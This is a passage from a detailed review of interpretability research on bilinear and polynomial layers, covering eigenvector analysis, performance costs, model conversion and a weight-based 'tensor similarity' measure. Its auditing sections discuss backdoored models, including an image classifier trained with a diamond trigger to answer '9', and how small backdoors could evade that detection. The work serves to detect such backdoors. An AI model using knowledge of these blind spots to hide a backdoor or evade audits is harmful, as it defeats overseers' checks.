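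This is the product $x_1 x_2$ again, as the eigenvalues show. Two of them, 0.62 and −0.66, stand out from the rest and resemble the ½ and −½ in the hand-worked example. A sentiment feature alone activates both eigenvectors about equally, so their contributions cancel. When a negation is also present, the positive contribution is larger. These two eigenvectors predict the output feature's activation with a correlation of 0.66, which rises to 0.76 at large activations. Pearce and colleagues acknowledge that they cherry-picked the circuit.

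The wider survey covered this model and two trained on web text, with 162 million and 335 million parameters. A single eigenvector predicted an output feature's activation with an average correlation of about 0.65, and with two eigenvectors the correlation was above 0.75 for most features. These figures count only tokens on which the feature is active, and correlations are generally lower when it is inactive. A correlation of 0.75 leaves nearly half of the variance unexplained. It is still surprising that two eigenvectors predict activations this well, because an interaction matrix in the largest of these models could have had hundreds of important eigenvalues.

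#### How much the dictionary contributes

The low-rank result depends heavily on the autoencoder. Pearce and colleagues trained five SAEs on the same layer of the largest model, each for twice as long as the one before, and again predicted the activations from two eigenvectors.

| Relative training time | Reconstruction error | Average correlation |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.17 | 0.17 |
| 2 | 0.16 | 0.28 |
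| 4 | 0.16 | 0.42 |
| 8 | 0.15 | 0.52 |
| 16 | 0.15 | 0.59 |

The layer's weights were the same throughout. The SAE from the first run had nearly the same error, but someone who stopped there would have concluded that the layer's interactions were too complicated to understand. The method reads interactions from the weights, but choosing which ones to read requires data, and a poor choice of output directions can hide the structure.

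In a one-layer model, one can use the output directions of tokens instead. *Weight-based Decomposition* did this for "swim" in a transformer trained on TinyStories. The first attempt mostly found grammatical patterns that would suit any verb, so the researchers subtracted the average direction of nine other verbs. One of the resulting eigenvectors responded to aquatic animals as subjects, and a negative one responded to water that nobody swims in, such as rain and puddles. But the strongest positive eigenvector responded to "love to" and also to putting on clothes, the latter because "swim" can begin "swimsuit".

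Another version of the method doesn't need output directions chosen in advance. It flattens the tensor into a matrix and uses singular value decomposition to find the output directions that account for most of the tensor's magnitude. On MNIST, the first direction separated digits with a strong vertical line (1, 4 and 7) from those with a strong horizontal line, mainly 5. Pearce and colleagues found these directions no easier to interpret than the digits themselves, and they didn't try the method on language.

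### The price in performance

Shazeer's bilinear model performed nearly as well as SwiGLU, which is important because readable weights would matter less if they made models much worse. Pearce and colleagues repeated the comparison with six-layer models of about 30 million parameters on TinyStories.

| Final loss | Bilinear | ReGLU | SwiGLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same number of passes over the data | 1.337 | 1.332 | 1.321 |
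| Same training time | 1.337 | 1.337 | 1.336 |

SwiGLU reached the bilinear model's loss with 6% fewer passes, but each pass took longer. Pearce and colleagues acknowledge that faster code for SwiGLU could restore its advantage.

*Tensor transformer variants are surprisingly performant* (Riggs, 2026) replaces attention as well as the feedforward layer. Ordinary attention turns its scores into weights with a softmax. *Bilinear attention* instead multiplies two sets of scores, which keeps everything polynomial. Riggs trained four models of about 500 million parameters on web text, one for each combination of SwiGLU or bilinear feedforward layers with ordinary or bilinear attention, and counted the steps each took to reach a loss of 3.0. The choice of feedforward layer made almost no difference. The fully bilinear model needed about 4% more data than the standard one.

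That figure is very uncertain, and Riggs's own estimate ranges from 15% worse to 10% better. Bilinear attention added about 10% more parameters, and Riggs treated all steps as equally fast even though ordinary attention had much better-optimised code. In smaller models, about the size of GPT-2 small, the bilinear versions did much worse, possibly because other people had tuned the training code for ordinary attention at that size. Riggs did not test models with many billions of parameters, and NVIDIA's comparison of squared ReLU and SwiGLU found that a small gap can grow at that scale.

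#### Converting a trained model

An existing SwiGLU model can be made purely multiplicative without retraining from scratch. Swish becomes linear as its parameter $\beta$ falls from 1 to 0, so one can remove the activation function gradually during further training. Pearce and colleagues did this with TinyLlama, a 1.1-billion-parameter model already trained on 3 trillion tokens. They lowered $\beta$ over 120 million tokens and trained for another 280 million. The converted model's loss was about 0.05 higher than that of a copy that kept Swish and was trained on the same text.

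An earlier attempt, in *Weight-based Decomposition*, better shows how long the gap lasts. After 500 million tokens, the converted model's validation loss was 2.354, still higher than the 2.294 the unconverted model had reached after 105 million. Lowering $\beta$ gradually was no better than setting it to zero at once.

The conversion used a tiny fraction of the original training data, which makes it attractive for auditing. But an auditor wants to know what the original model does, and the paper warns that conversion may alter the model's knowledge and circuits unpredictably. The experiments measured the loss but didn't check whether the features survived.

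### Putting a gentle gate back

Abohwo and Mosen (2025), in *Preserving Bilinear Weight Spectra with a Signed and Shrunk Quadratic Activation Function*, tried to keep the readable weights without the loss in performance. Their layer, SQS-GLU, uses the gate

$$\phi(g) = \frac{g - c\,\text{sgn}(g)}{1 + \lambda |g|}, \qquad c = 0.01,\ \lambda = 0.5$$

where $\text{sgn}(g)$ is the sign of $g$. For small inputs the gate is nearly linear, so the layer is nearly bilinear. For larger ones it flattens out, giving 0.66 at 1 and 1.20 at 3, and it never reaches 2. Like the bilinear gate, it lets negative inputs through with their sign.

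Abohwo and Mosen trained one-layer networks on the two image datasets, decomposed their weights using Pearce and colleagues' method, and compared the eigenvectors with those of bilinear networks. The most important eigenvectors had a cosine similarity of 0.95, and no average similarity fell below 0.5.

This is one of the few direct comparisons of what networks learn with and without an activation function, but it lacks the most useful controls. Abohwo and Mosen do not report the similarity between bilinear networks trained from different seeds, which was only 0.8 to 0.9 in the experiments of Pearce and colleagues, under different training settings. They also did not compute the eigenvectors of their SwiGLU and ReGLU networks, which would have taken little extra work. If those had matched the bilinear ones equally well, the special gate would be unnecessary for this purpose.

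The eigenvectors are also less informative for an SQS-GLU layer than for a bilinear layer. With $g=3$ and a linear input of 1, the bilinear neuron outputs 3 and the SQS-GLU neuron outputs 1.20, so a decomposition that ignores the gate's nonlinearity does not sum to the SQS-GLU layer's output.

On MNIST, SQS-GLU had a lower final loss than the bilinear layer (0.083 against 0.143), but SwiGLU's was lower still (0.073). On TinyStories, all five activation functions finished with losses between 1.902 and 1.907, too close to rank. The TinyStories models had four layers and only 128 dimensions, and their sample stories are barely coherent.

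### Several layers at once

Each additional bilinear layer doubles the maximum degree of the polynomial, so two layers give products of up to four inputs and $L$ layers give products of up to $2^L$. With 768 inputs, there are about 295,000 different products of two inputs, 15 billion of four and $3 \times 10^{18}$ of eight, which makes writing out the polynomial infeasible after the second layer.

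One alternative is to work backwards. *Weight-based Decomposition* decomposed the second layer of an MNIST network, then used each of its eigenvectors as an output direction for the first. For the digit 6, one large positive eigenvector drew on sharp strokes specific to a 6, and one large negative eigenvector drew on vague 6-like shapes. The authors suggest that this lets the network reject near misses, because a digit that only roughly resembles a 6 activates the negative eigenvector more than the positive one. But each eigenvector leads to hundreds more in the layer before it, so this method doesn't scale either.

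In *Compositionality Unlocks Deep Interpretable Models*, Dooms, Gauderis and colleagues (2025) avoid both explosions by never writing out the whole polynomial. They keep each layer's tensor separate and calculate how much each hidden direction matters to the complete network. In outline, the algorithm works up from the input and moves any redundancy in one layer's weights into the next. It then works back down from the output, finds the directions that the later layers depend on and discards the rest.

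They applied it to a three-layer network that recognises house numbers in photographs. They could remove about 70% of the hidden dimensions without losing any accuracy, and about 90% with a small loss. The network's weight tensors seemed to use between 83 and 229 dimensions when analysed individually, but only between 2 and 13 when analysed in the context of the whole network. The first two layers were nearly linear, with about 90% of their weight on products with the constant input, and most of the nonlinear multiplication happened in the last layer. That multiplication is essential, because a purely linear model gets only 23% of the digits right.

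The bilinear networks were slightly less accurate than the ReLU baseline, although the paper's abstract describes their accuracy as equal. With one to four layers, the bilinear networks scored 83.8% to 86.5% and the ReLU networks 85.7% to 88.0%. Four bilinear layers did about as well as two ReLU layers. The algorithm's running time also grows with the fourth power of the width, so a layer with the 4,096 dimensions of a model like OLMo-7B would take about 65,000 times as long as one with the 256 used here.

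### Normalisation and softmax

A real transformer contains other operations that aren't polynomials. The usual normalisation step divides the residual stream by a number $r$ that depends on its length. For a single bilinear layer, this turns out to be almost harmless:

$$u \cdot \text{FFN}(x/r) = \frac{1}{r^2} \sum_k \lambda_k\,(e_k \cdot x)^2$$

Every term shrinks by the same factor, so the eigenvectors and their relative contributions are unchanged. But adding the layer's output back to the residual stream causes a problem, because only the output contains $r^2$. After two layers, the result is no longer a polynomial in the input.

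There are ways around the problem of normalisation, at least in small models. Dooms and colleagues divide by one average for a whole batch of images and absorb that number into the weights after training. The one-layer language model in *Weight-based Decomposition* did equally well without normalisation. Riggs argues that the common form of normalisation fits into the tensor framework, but concedes that another normalisation step, inside the attention of the 500-million-parameter models, does not.

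Softmax attention is a bigger obstacle. Sharkey expanded a one-layer transformer into paths, in which each of the two inputs to a product comes either from the current token or through an attention head. The expansion is exact, but it treats the attention pattern as given. In the one-layer TinyStories model, 99 of the 100 strongest interactions for one head in effect predicted a quotation mark after a verb such as "shouted" followed by a comma or a colon. Those weights show what happens if the head attends to the verb, but whether it does depends on the text.

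Bilinear attention removes this obstacle but makes the previous one worse. According to Nissen Gonzalez and colleagues, a bilinear attention layer is a polynomial of degree five, so a block that also has a bilinear feedforward layer has degree ten, and a stack of twelve blocks has degree $10^{12}$. Bilinear attention also tends to spread attention over more tokens than softmax does. *Tensor Methods for Language Models* (2026), a survey, describes TensorLens, which instead keeps the ordinary transformer and expresses all of it as one tensor. But that tensor changes with the input, so one still has to run the model to obtain it.

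The right algebra doesn't guarantee understanding, either. In *If you're interpreting less than 1b parameter models…* (2026), Riggs recommends these architectures to other researchers and conservatively estimates that they are 90% as efficient as a normal transformer. But Riggs also admits to not yet being able to interpret even a bilinear transformer the size of GPT-2 small, and calls reverse-engineering a single language task in one "STILL REALLY HARD".

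### Readable weights and learned features

The eigendecomposition follows from the formula of a bilinear layer, so it would also work on a layer with random weights, although the eigenvectors would then mean nothing. Pearce and colleagues found strokes and negations in trained layers, which is evidence that training puts sensible structure into them. ReLU and SwiGLU models may have the same structure, but nobody can apply the same exact decomposition to those models to look for it.

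The hidden-rule experiment is, if anything, evidence for the opposite. Researchers recovered the same rule from the original network and the bilinear one, and the main difference was how much work this took. But one toy task with a very simple answer can't settle the question for language models.

TinyLlama offers a more realistic test. The original and converted models started from the same weights, so their residual streams should still have roughly the same axes, which makes them much easier to compare than separately trained models. A crosscoder could show which features the conversion added or removed, and so whether features learned with SwiGLU remain without it. The copy that kept its gate would serve as a control for the extra training. Testing whether a bilinear model would have learned those features in the first place would require training both kinds from the start, which Riggs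 has already done at 500 million parameters, releasing the models.

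## Does the choice of nonlinearity make a model easier to audit?

Suppose a language model has a *backdoor* that makes it write insecure code when a certain phrase appears in the prompt, though it behaves normally otherwise. An auditor who examines the model's internals could still miss the backdoor. The auditor might never look at the neurons involved, which is a failure of *coverage*. The auditor might rely on an approximation that reproduces those neurons' outputs but computes them differently, which is a failure of *faithfulness*. Or the auditor's description might be right for all the text used to produce it but wrong for the trigger phrase, which is a failure of *validity on unseen inputs*.

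### Coverage

Most circuit studies start from a behaviour researchers already know about, such as subject–verb agreement, and look for the components responsible. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) points out that this works well for a known target but gives no overall account of what a model contains. The paper instead examines what each individual weight does in models whose weights are mostly zero.

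A bilinear layer offers another kind of coverage. For a chosen output direction, the eigenvectors of the interaction matrix account for everything the layer writes along it. An auditor who reads only the most important ones can also limit what the rest could do. If $\lambda$ is the largest eigenvalue left out, in absolute value, the discarded terms can't change the output by more than

$$|\lambda|\,\|x\|^2$$

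for any input $x$. This limit can be loose. A normalised input with 768 coordinates has a squared length of about 768, so a discarded eigenvalue of only 0.01 still allows a change of 7.7, though only for an input that lies entirely along the discarded eigenvector. SwiGLU layers have limits of this kind too, because Swish never exceeds its input in absolute value. But one has to add up each neuron's largest possible contribution, which ignores any cancellation between neurons.

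Covering a layer completely also means reading about 590,000 terms, because each of the 768 output directions has 768 eigenvectors. That count doesn't include how layers combine. Some nonlinearities make coverage worse, as SoLU may have done by hiding weak features behind strong ones.

### Faithfulness

A transcoder can closely match a layer's outputs but compute them differently. Nissen Gonzalez and colleagues argue that this is worse than an incomplete description, because the transcoder describes a different algorithm. The eigendecomposition of a bilinear layer avoids the problem because it only rewrites the layer's own formula. Order-preserving functions help less directly, by making a neuron's weights a better guide to its inputs, though Oskin's models with such functions were harder to edit.

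SwiGLU layers also have an exact description, but only for one input at a time. *Equivalent Linear Mappings of Large Language Models* (2025) freezes the gate at its value for the current input $x^*$, which leaves a linear function of $x$:

$$\text{Swish}(x^* \cdot w)\,(x \cdot v)$$

At $x = x^*$, the frozen version equals the neuron's true activation. The method works on Llama 3.2, Gemma 3 and Qwen 3 without retraining. However, the two can differ at other inputs. If the gate input is 3 and the linear input is 2 at $x^*$, the activation is 5.72. Doubling $x$ raises the true activation to 23.9, while the frozen version gives 11.4. An auditor could therefore collect an exact linear map for every prompt in a dataset and still not know what the layer does on a new prompt.

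### Comparing networks by their weights

Sparse autoencoders, transcoders and neuron descriptions all depend on a sample of text, and whoever plants a backdoor will choose a trigger that ordinary samples don't contain. A bilinear layer's weights describe its behaviour on every input, including the trigger, but an auditor would still have to recognise the backdoor among hundreds of thousands of terms. It may be easier to compare the model with an earlier version and check whether anything has changed.

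This is the purpose of *tensor similarity*, which Nissen Gonzalez and colleagues introduced in May 2026. For two networks $A$ and $B$ with one bilinear layer each, let $S_k^A$ and $S_k^B$ be the symmetric interaction matrices for output $k$. The similarity is

$$\text{sim}(A,B) = \frac{\sum_k \langle S_k^A, S_k^B\rangle}{\sqrt{\sum_k \|S_k^A\|^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_k \|S_k^B\|^2}}$$

where $\langle S, T\rangle$ multiplies matching entries and adds up the results, and $\|S\|^2 = \langle S, S\rangle$. This is the ordinary cosine similarity of two long lists of coefficients. It ranges from −1 to 1.

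Many changes to the weights don't affect these coefficients. Renumbering the neurons only reorders a sum. Doubling one read direction and halving the other leaves their product unchanged, and symmetrising the matrices removes any difference due to swapping the two. The earlier neuron that computes $(x_1+x_2)(x_1-x_2)$ and its equivalent pair of squaring neurons have a tensor similarity of 1, although their original interaction matrices have a cosine of only 0.71. The two networks must have the same input and output axes, such as pixels and digit classes, but any change of axes between layers cancels out.

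### Layer by layer

A deep network has too many coefficients to write out, so the method updates a table $G$ layer by layer. At each depth, $G$ has a row for each coordinate of $A$ and a column for each coordinate of $B$, and each entry measures how much the two coordinates overlap as functions of the input. Both networks start from the same input, so $G$ starts as the identity matrix.

At each bilinear layer, one compares neuron $i$ of $A$, with directions $w_i$, $v_i$ and $o_i$, with neuron $j$ of $B$, whose directions have a prime:

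$$E_{ij} = (w_i^\top G\, w_j')(v_i^\top G\, v_j') + (w_i^\top G\, v_j')(v_i^\top G\, w_j')$$

The second term matches the read directions the other way round, which takes care of the symmetrising. The write directions then turn these comparisons into the table for the next layer:

$$G_{\text{new}} = \sum_{i,j} E_{ij}\, o_i\, o_j'^\top$$

After the last layer, the overlap between the two networks is the sum of the diagonal of $G$. Their similarity is this overlap divided by the square root of the product of the two networks' overlaps with themselves. In the example above, all three overlaps are 4, so the similarity is 1. Each extra layer adds only a few matrix multiplications to the calculation.

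This shortcut symmetrises each layer separately, so it can give a low score to two networks that compute the same function. For example, one two-layer network might compute $x_1^2x_2^2$ by squaring $x_1x_2$, and another by multiplying $x_1^2$ by $x_2^2$. Their first layers have no coefficients in common, so the recursion gives a similarity of 0 even though the functions are identical. A score of exactly 1 still guarantees that the networks compute the same function up to scale.

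### Which inputs count

Tensor similarity needs no data, but it does assume a distribution of inputs, in which every coordinate is an independent draw from a standard normal distribution. For two quadratic functions with symmetric matrices $S$ and $T$, the average product of the outputs is then

$$\mathbb{E}\left[(x^\top S x)(x^\top T x)\right] = 2\langle S, T\rangle + \text{tr}(S)\,\text{tr}(T)$$

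where the trace, tr, is the sum of the diagonal entries. The recursion above keeps the first term and leaves out the second. Nissen Gonzalez and colleagues call it a very tight approximation in a post about the paper, but the difference isn't always small. The functions $x_1^2$ and $x_2^2$ have a similarity of 0 by the recursion and 1/3 by the full formula, because neither output is ever negative.

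To test other distributions, they trained small bilinear networks to find the second-largest of four numbers, using nine kinds of input. Tensor similarity had a correlation above 0.9 with the similarity of the networks' outputs for eight of them. The correlation fell to 0.61 when the last number was always −10, since the networks then had many weights that never affected the answer. A bilinear layer without biases gives the same output for $x$ and $-x$, so accuracy was about 50% or lower on the six distributions symmetric around zero.

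Text does not resemble normally distributed noise. A commenter on the post objected that, for a language model, differences on random strings would account for most of the dissimilarity. One of the researchers replied that they consider this an advantage, and that one can also replace the standard distribution with one based on a chosen dataset. An auditor looking for strange triggers wants to include strange inputs, but a score dominated by random strings could hide a difference that matters.

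### Grokking and a backdoor

Nissen Gonzalez and colleagues first tested whether the measure follows known changes during training. They trained a bilinear layer with 64 neurons to add two numbers modulo 113, using 60% of the 12,769 pairs. The network memorised those pairs immediately and much later jumped from chance to perfect accuracy on the rest, a delayed improvement called *grokking*. They compared every pair of saved checkpoints and found three blocks of similar networks, corresponding to the untrained network, memorisation and the final solution. The measure also showed that the network kept changing after accuracy had reached 100%. The network's Fourier frequencies confirmed this, as they settled only near the end of training. The researchers didn't plot a competing measure for this task.

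The backdoor experiment is more relevant to auditing. The researchers first trained a model with one bilinear layer of 256 neurons to classify greyscale photographs of house numbers. They then continued training after adding a small black diamond to 10% of the images and labelling those images "9". The resulting model answered "9" for 96% of images with the diamond and classified 81% of clean test images correctly.

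They compared checkpoints from before and after the attack using several measures. The table shows the average similarity between checkpoints on the same side of the attack minus the average similarity between checkpoints on opposite sides, so a higher number means a clearer separation.

| Measure | Separation | What it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Outputs on clean images | 0.09 | Ordinary data |
| Cosine of the raw weights | 0.15 | Weights |
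| Tensor similarity | 0.24 | Weights |
| Tensor similarity, output "9" only | 0.43 | Weights and the target class |
| Outputs on images with the diamond | 0.62 | The trigger |

Tensor similarity detects a change that clean images barely reveal, but it does only modestly better than comparing the raw weights. The 0.43 figure also depends on already knowing which class to examine, and the researchers concede in their post that choosing "9" in advance would be cheating. One could check all ten classes, but "4" changed as well. The researchers don't report how much the similarity would have fallen after the same amount of extra training on clean images. In a related experiment, they added digits to the training set and removed them, and the results suggest that ordinary extra training changes the similarity little.

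The method needs an earlier checkpoint that the auditor trusts, and there may be none if the backdoor was there from the start. An auditor who knows what kind of change to look for may be able to get around this by building a signature of that change in a separate model. The researchers took the difference between two checkpoints of another network, from before and after it learned the digit 9, and compared that difference with their main network. The similarity rose and fell as the main network learned, forgot and relearned the digit, even though the two networks had started from different seeds.

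A small backdoor could also escape notice. If it adds a component at right angles to the network's existing coefficients and a tenth as long, the similarity between the old and new networks is still $1/\sqrt{1.01}$, or about 0.995. Checking one output at a time helps, because the added component is larger relative to that output's coefficients alone, but a language model has tens of thousands of outputs to check.

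The only language model in the study had 2.9 million parameters and consisted of two bilinear attention layers, with no feedforward layers. Tensor similarity showed distinct phases in its training that the other measures didn't clearly separate. The researchers didn't investigate what had changed between those phases.

### Turning a trained layer into a polynomial

An auditor usually receives a model that already has GELU or SwiGLU layers. The auditor can approximate these layers without changing the model, instead of training the gate away as in the TinyLlama experiment.

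Belrose and Rigg (2025), in *Converting MLPs into Polynomials in Closed Form*, derive the best polynomial approximation directly from a layer's weights. They assume that the inputs follow a normal distribution with a known mean and covariance. Each pre-activation is then normal too, which reduces the problem to integrals over one or two variables. In the linear approximation, a line with the activation function's average slope replaces the function. The quadratic approximation also uses its average curvature. For a ReLU neuron with a standard normal pre-activation, this gives

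$$\text{ReLU}(z) \approx 0.20 + 0.50z + 0.20z^2$$

which explains 97% of the variance in the neuron's output, compared with 73% for the best straight line.

| Pre-activation | −6 | −3 | 0 | 3 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 0 | 0 | 0 | 3 | 6 |
| Quadratic | 4.4 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 3.5 | 10.4 |

The approximation fits most inputs well but rare ones poorly. Its accuracy also depends on the neuron. If a neuron's pre-activations average −1 instead of 0, so that 84% of them are negative, the best quadratic explains only 80% of the variance. Pre-activations in trained language models are often mostly negative, so the standard case, with a mean of 0, may overstate the approximation's accuracy for these models.

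Belrose and Rigg tested their method on a digit classifier with one hidden ReLU layer. The quadratic explained over 95% of the variance in the classifier's outputs on synthetic digits drawn from normal distributions. They couldn't compute this fit entirely from the formula, since 784 pixels have over 300,000 pairwise products, whose covariance matrix has 95 billion entries. They therefore started from the formula for independent pixels and improved the fit by training.

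There is also good evidence that the linear approximation identified directions the original network relied on. Removing the four most important ones from the images lowered the network's accuracy to below 50%. Removing all ten brought it close to chance, although people could still read the digits.

The quadratic approximation gives up the exactness that makes bilinear layers attractive, though. It drops all terms of degree three or higher, which would take too much computation for layers of realistic width. Belrose and Rigg acknowledge that their approach can do little by itself if the best quadratic fits badly. The fit is also least reliable on unusual inputs, which could include those with a backdoor trigger.

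### Do real language models fit?

Belrose and Rigg didn't test a transformer. In *How Linear Is a Transformer Feed-Forward Block?*, Whipp (2026) tried simpler approximations of every feedforward layer in GPT-2 and Pythia-160M, which use GELU, and llama-160m, which uses SwiGLU. Like Balogh, Whipp replaced one layer at a time with the best linear map, fitted on Wikipedia text.

| Layer | Variance explained | Rise in perplexity |
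|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, first | 0.79 | 2.6 |
| GPT-2, second | 0.95 | 1.1 |
| Pythia-160M, second | 0.45 | 63 |
| llama-160m, first | 0.96 | 76 |
| llama-160m, second | 0.47 | 19 |

The two GELU models differ greatly, as Balogh's did. A linear map that fits well may still be a poor replacement. The map for llama's first layer explains 96% of the variance, but substituting it ruins the model. As with sparse autoencoders, a few dominant output coordinates can inflate the variance explained. In GPT-2's third layer, the linear map explains 99.6% of the variance overall but only 16% for the median coordinate.

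Whipp then added a quadratic term made of 16 products. It typically explained less than one further percentage point of the variance, for SwiGLU as well as GELU. Whipp concludes that what remains isn't a simple product of inputs. But these layers have 3,072 neurons, so 16 products may be too few, and a purely bilinear layer of that width could fail the same test. When llama's first layer was replaced, even this small term reduced the damage from 76 to 43, though it raised the variance explained by only 0.002.

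Larger models may be even harder to audit. In the two layers of TinyLlama that Whipp examined, a linear map explained 4% to 7% of the variance. Before using eigenvectors to audit a large SwiGLU model, an auditor would need to know how well a full quadratic fits its layers, and nobody has yet reported this.

### Should developers build auditable models?

None of the work on readable nonlinearities reports an audit in which the activation function helped someone find a planted or real problem in a language model. The closest case is the black diamond, in a one-layer image classifier. The argument for adopting these architectures therefore rests on what their algebra might make possible.

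Riggs, who also worked on tensor similarity, makes the most ambitious version of the argument in *Black Boxes for Low-Stakes, Interpretable AI for High-Stakes* (2026). General models could stay opaque where people can check their output, as with mathematical proofs, while banks, hospitals and power grids would use narrow models that people fully understand. Riggs thinks such models would sell even if they were ten times less efficient, partly because networks for medical imaging have only about 10 to 150 million parameters. Once a safer option exists, regulators can also require it. For example, American radiologists set up voluntary accreditation for mammography in 1987, and Congress made it compulsory in 1992.

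The obvious objection to switching is that a bilinear model has to be trained from scratch, according to *Tensor Methods for Language Models*, although the TinyLlama conversion was a compromise that took less compute. Riggs's encouraging results also only cover models up to 500 million parameters. In *Tensor transformer variants are surprisingly performant*, Riggs doubts that anyone would deploy a frontier model with this architecture if it were, say, 50% worse at scale, but still considers interpreting the existing models more urgent than testing larger ones.

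Gated models are also less opaque than this argument implies. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* traced small circuits through ordinary SwiGLU neurons, without a new architecture or extra training. This kind of tracing shows what a model does only on the prompts an auditor tries, so it can miss triggers the auditor hasn't thought of. But it already works on the kind of models that companies deploy.

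In *Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI*, Neel Nanda, a co-author of the transcoder paper, argues that the problems with interpretability in general don't look fundamentally easier than those of testing a model from the outside. Nanda expects interpretability to improve safeguards but not to make them highly reliable, unless the field goes through a major paradigm shift. Riggs gave tensor networks a 40% chance of solving the whole problem, is extremely pessimistic about interpretability without them, and would presumably count them as such a shift.

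Yet Riggs says the main obstacle is conceptual. Tensor networks can be used to compute almost any property of a model exactly, but researchers don't yet know how to use them to define a feature, a circuit or simplicity. Expanding the polynomial produces the explosion of terms described earlier. A commenter on Riggs's earlier post said Redwood Research tried something similar with ordinary networks in 2022, and Riggs agreed that the approach would fail for tensor transformers too.

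The case for switching nonlinearity is strongest for small, specialised models. Riggs has tested performance on models larger than a typical medical imaging network, and a hospital or regulator could require a particular architecture. Auditors of frontier models can't choose the architecture and, for now, have to work with SwiGLU or one of its capped variants.
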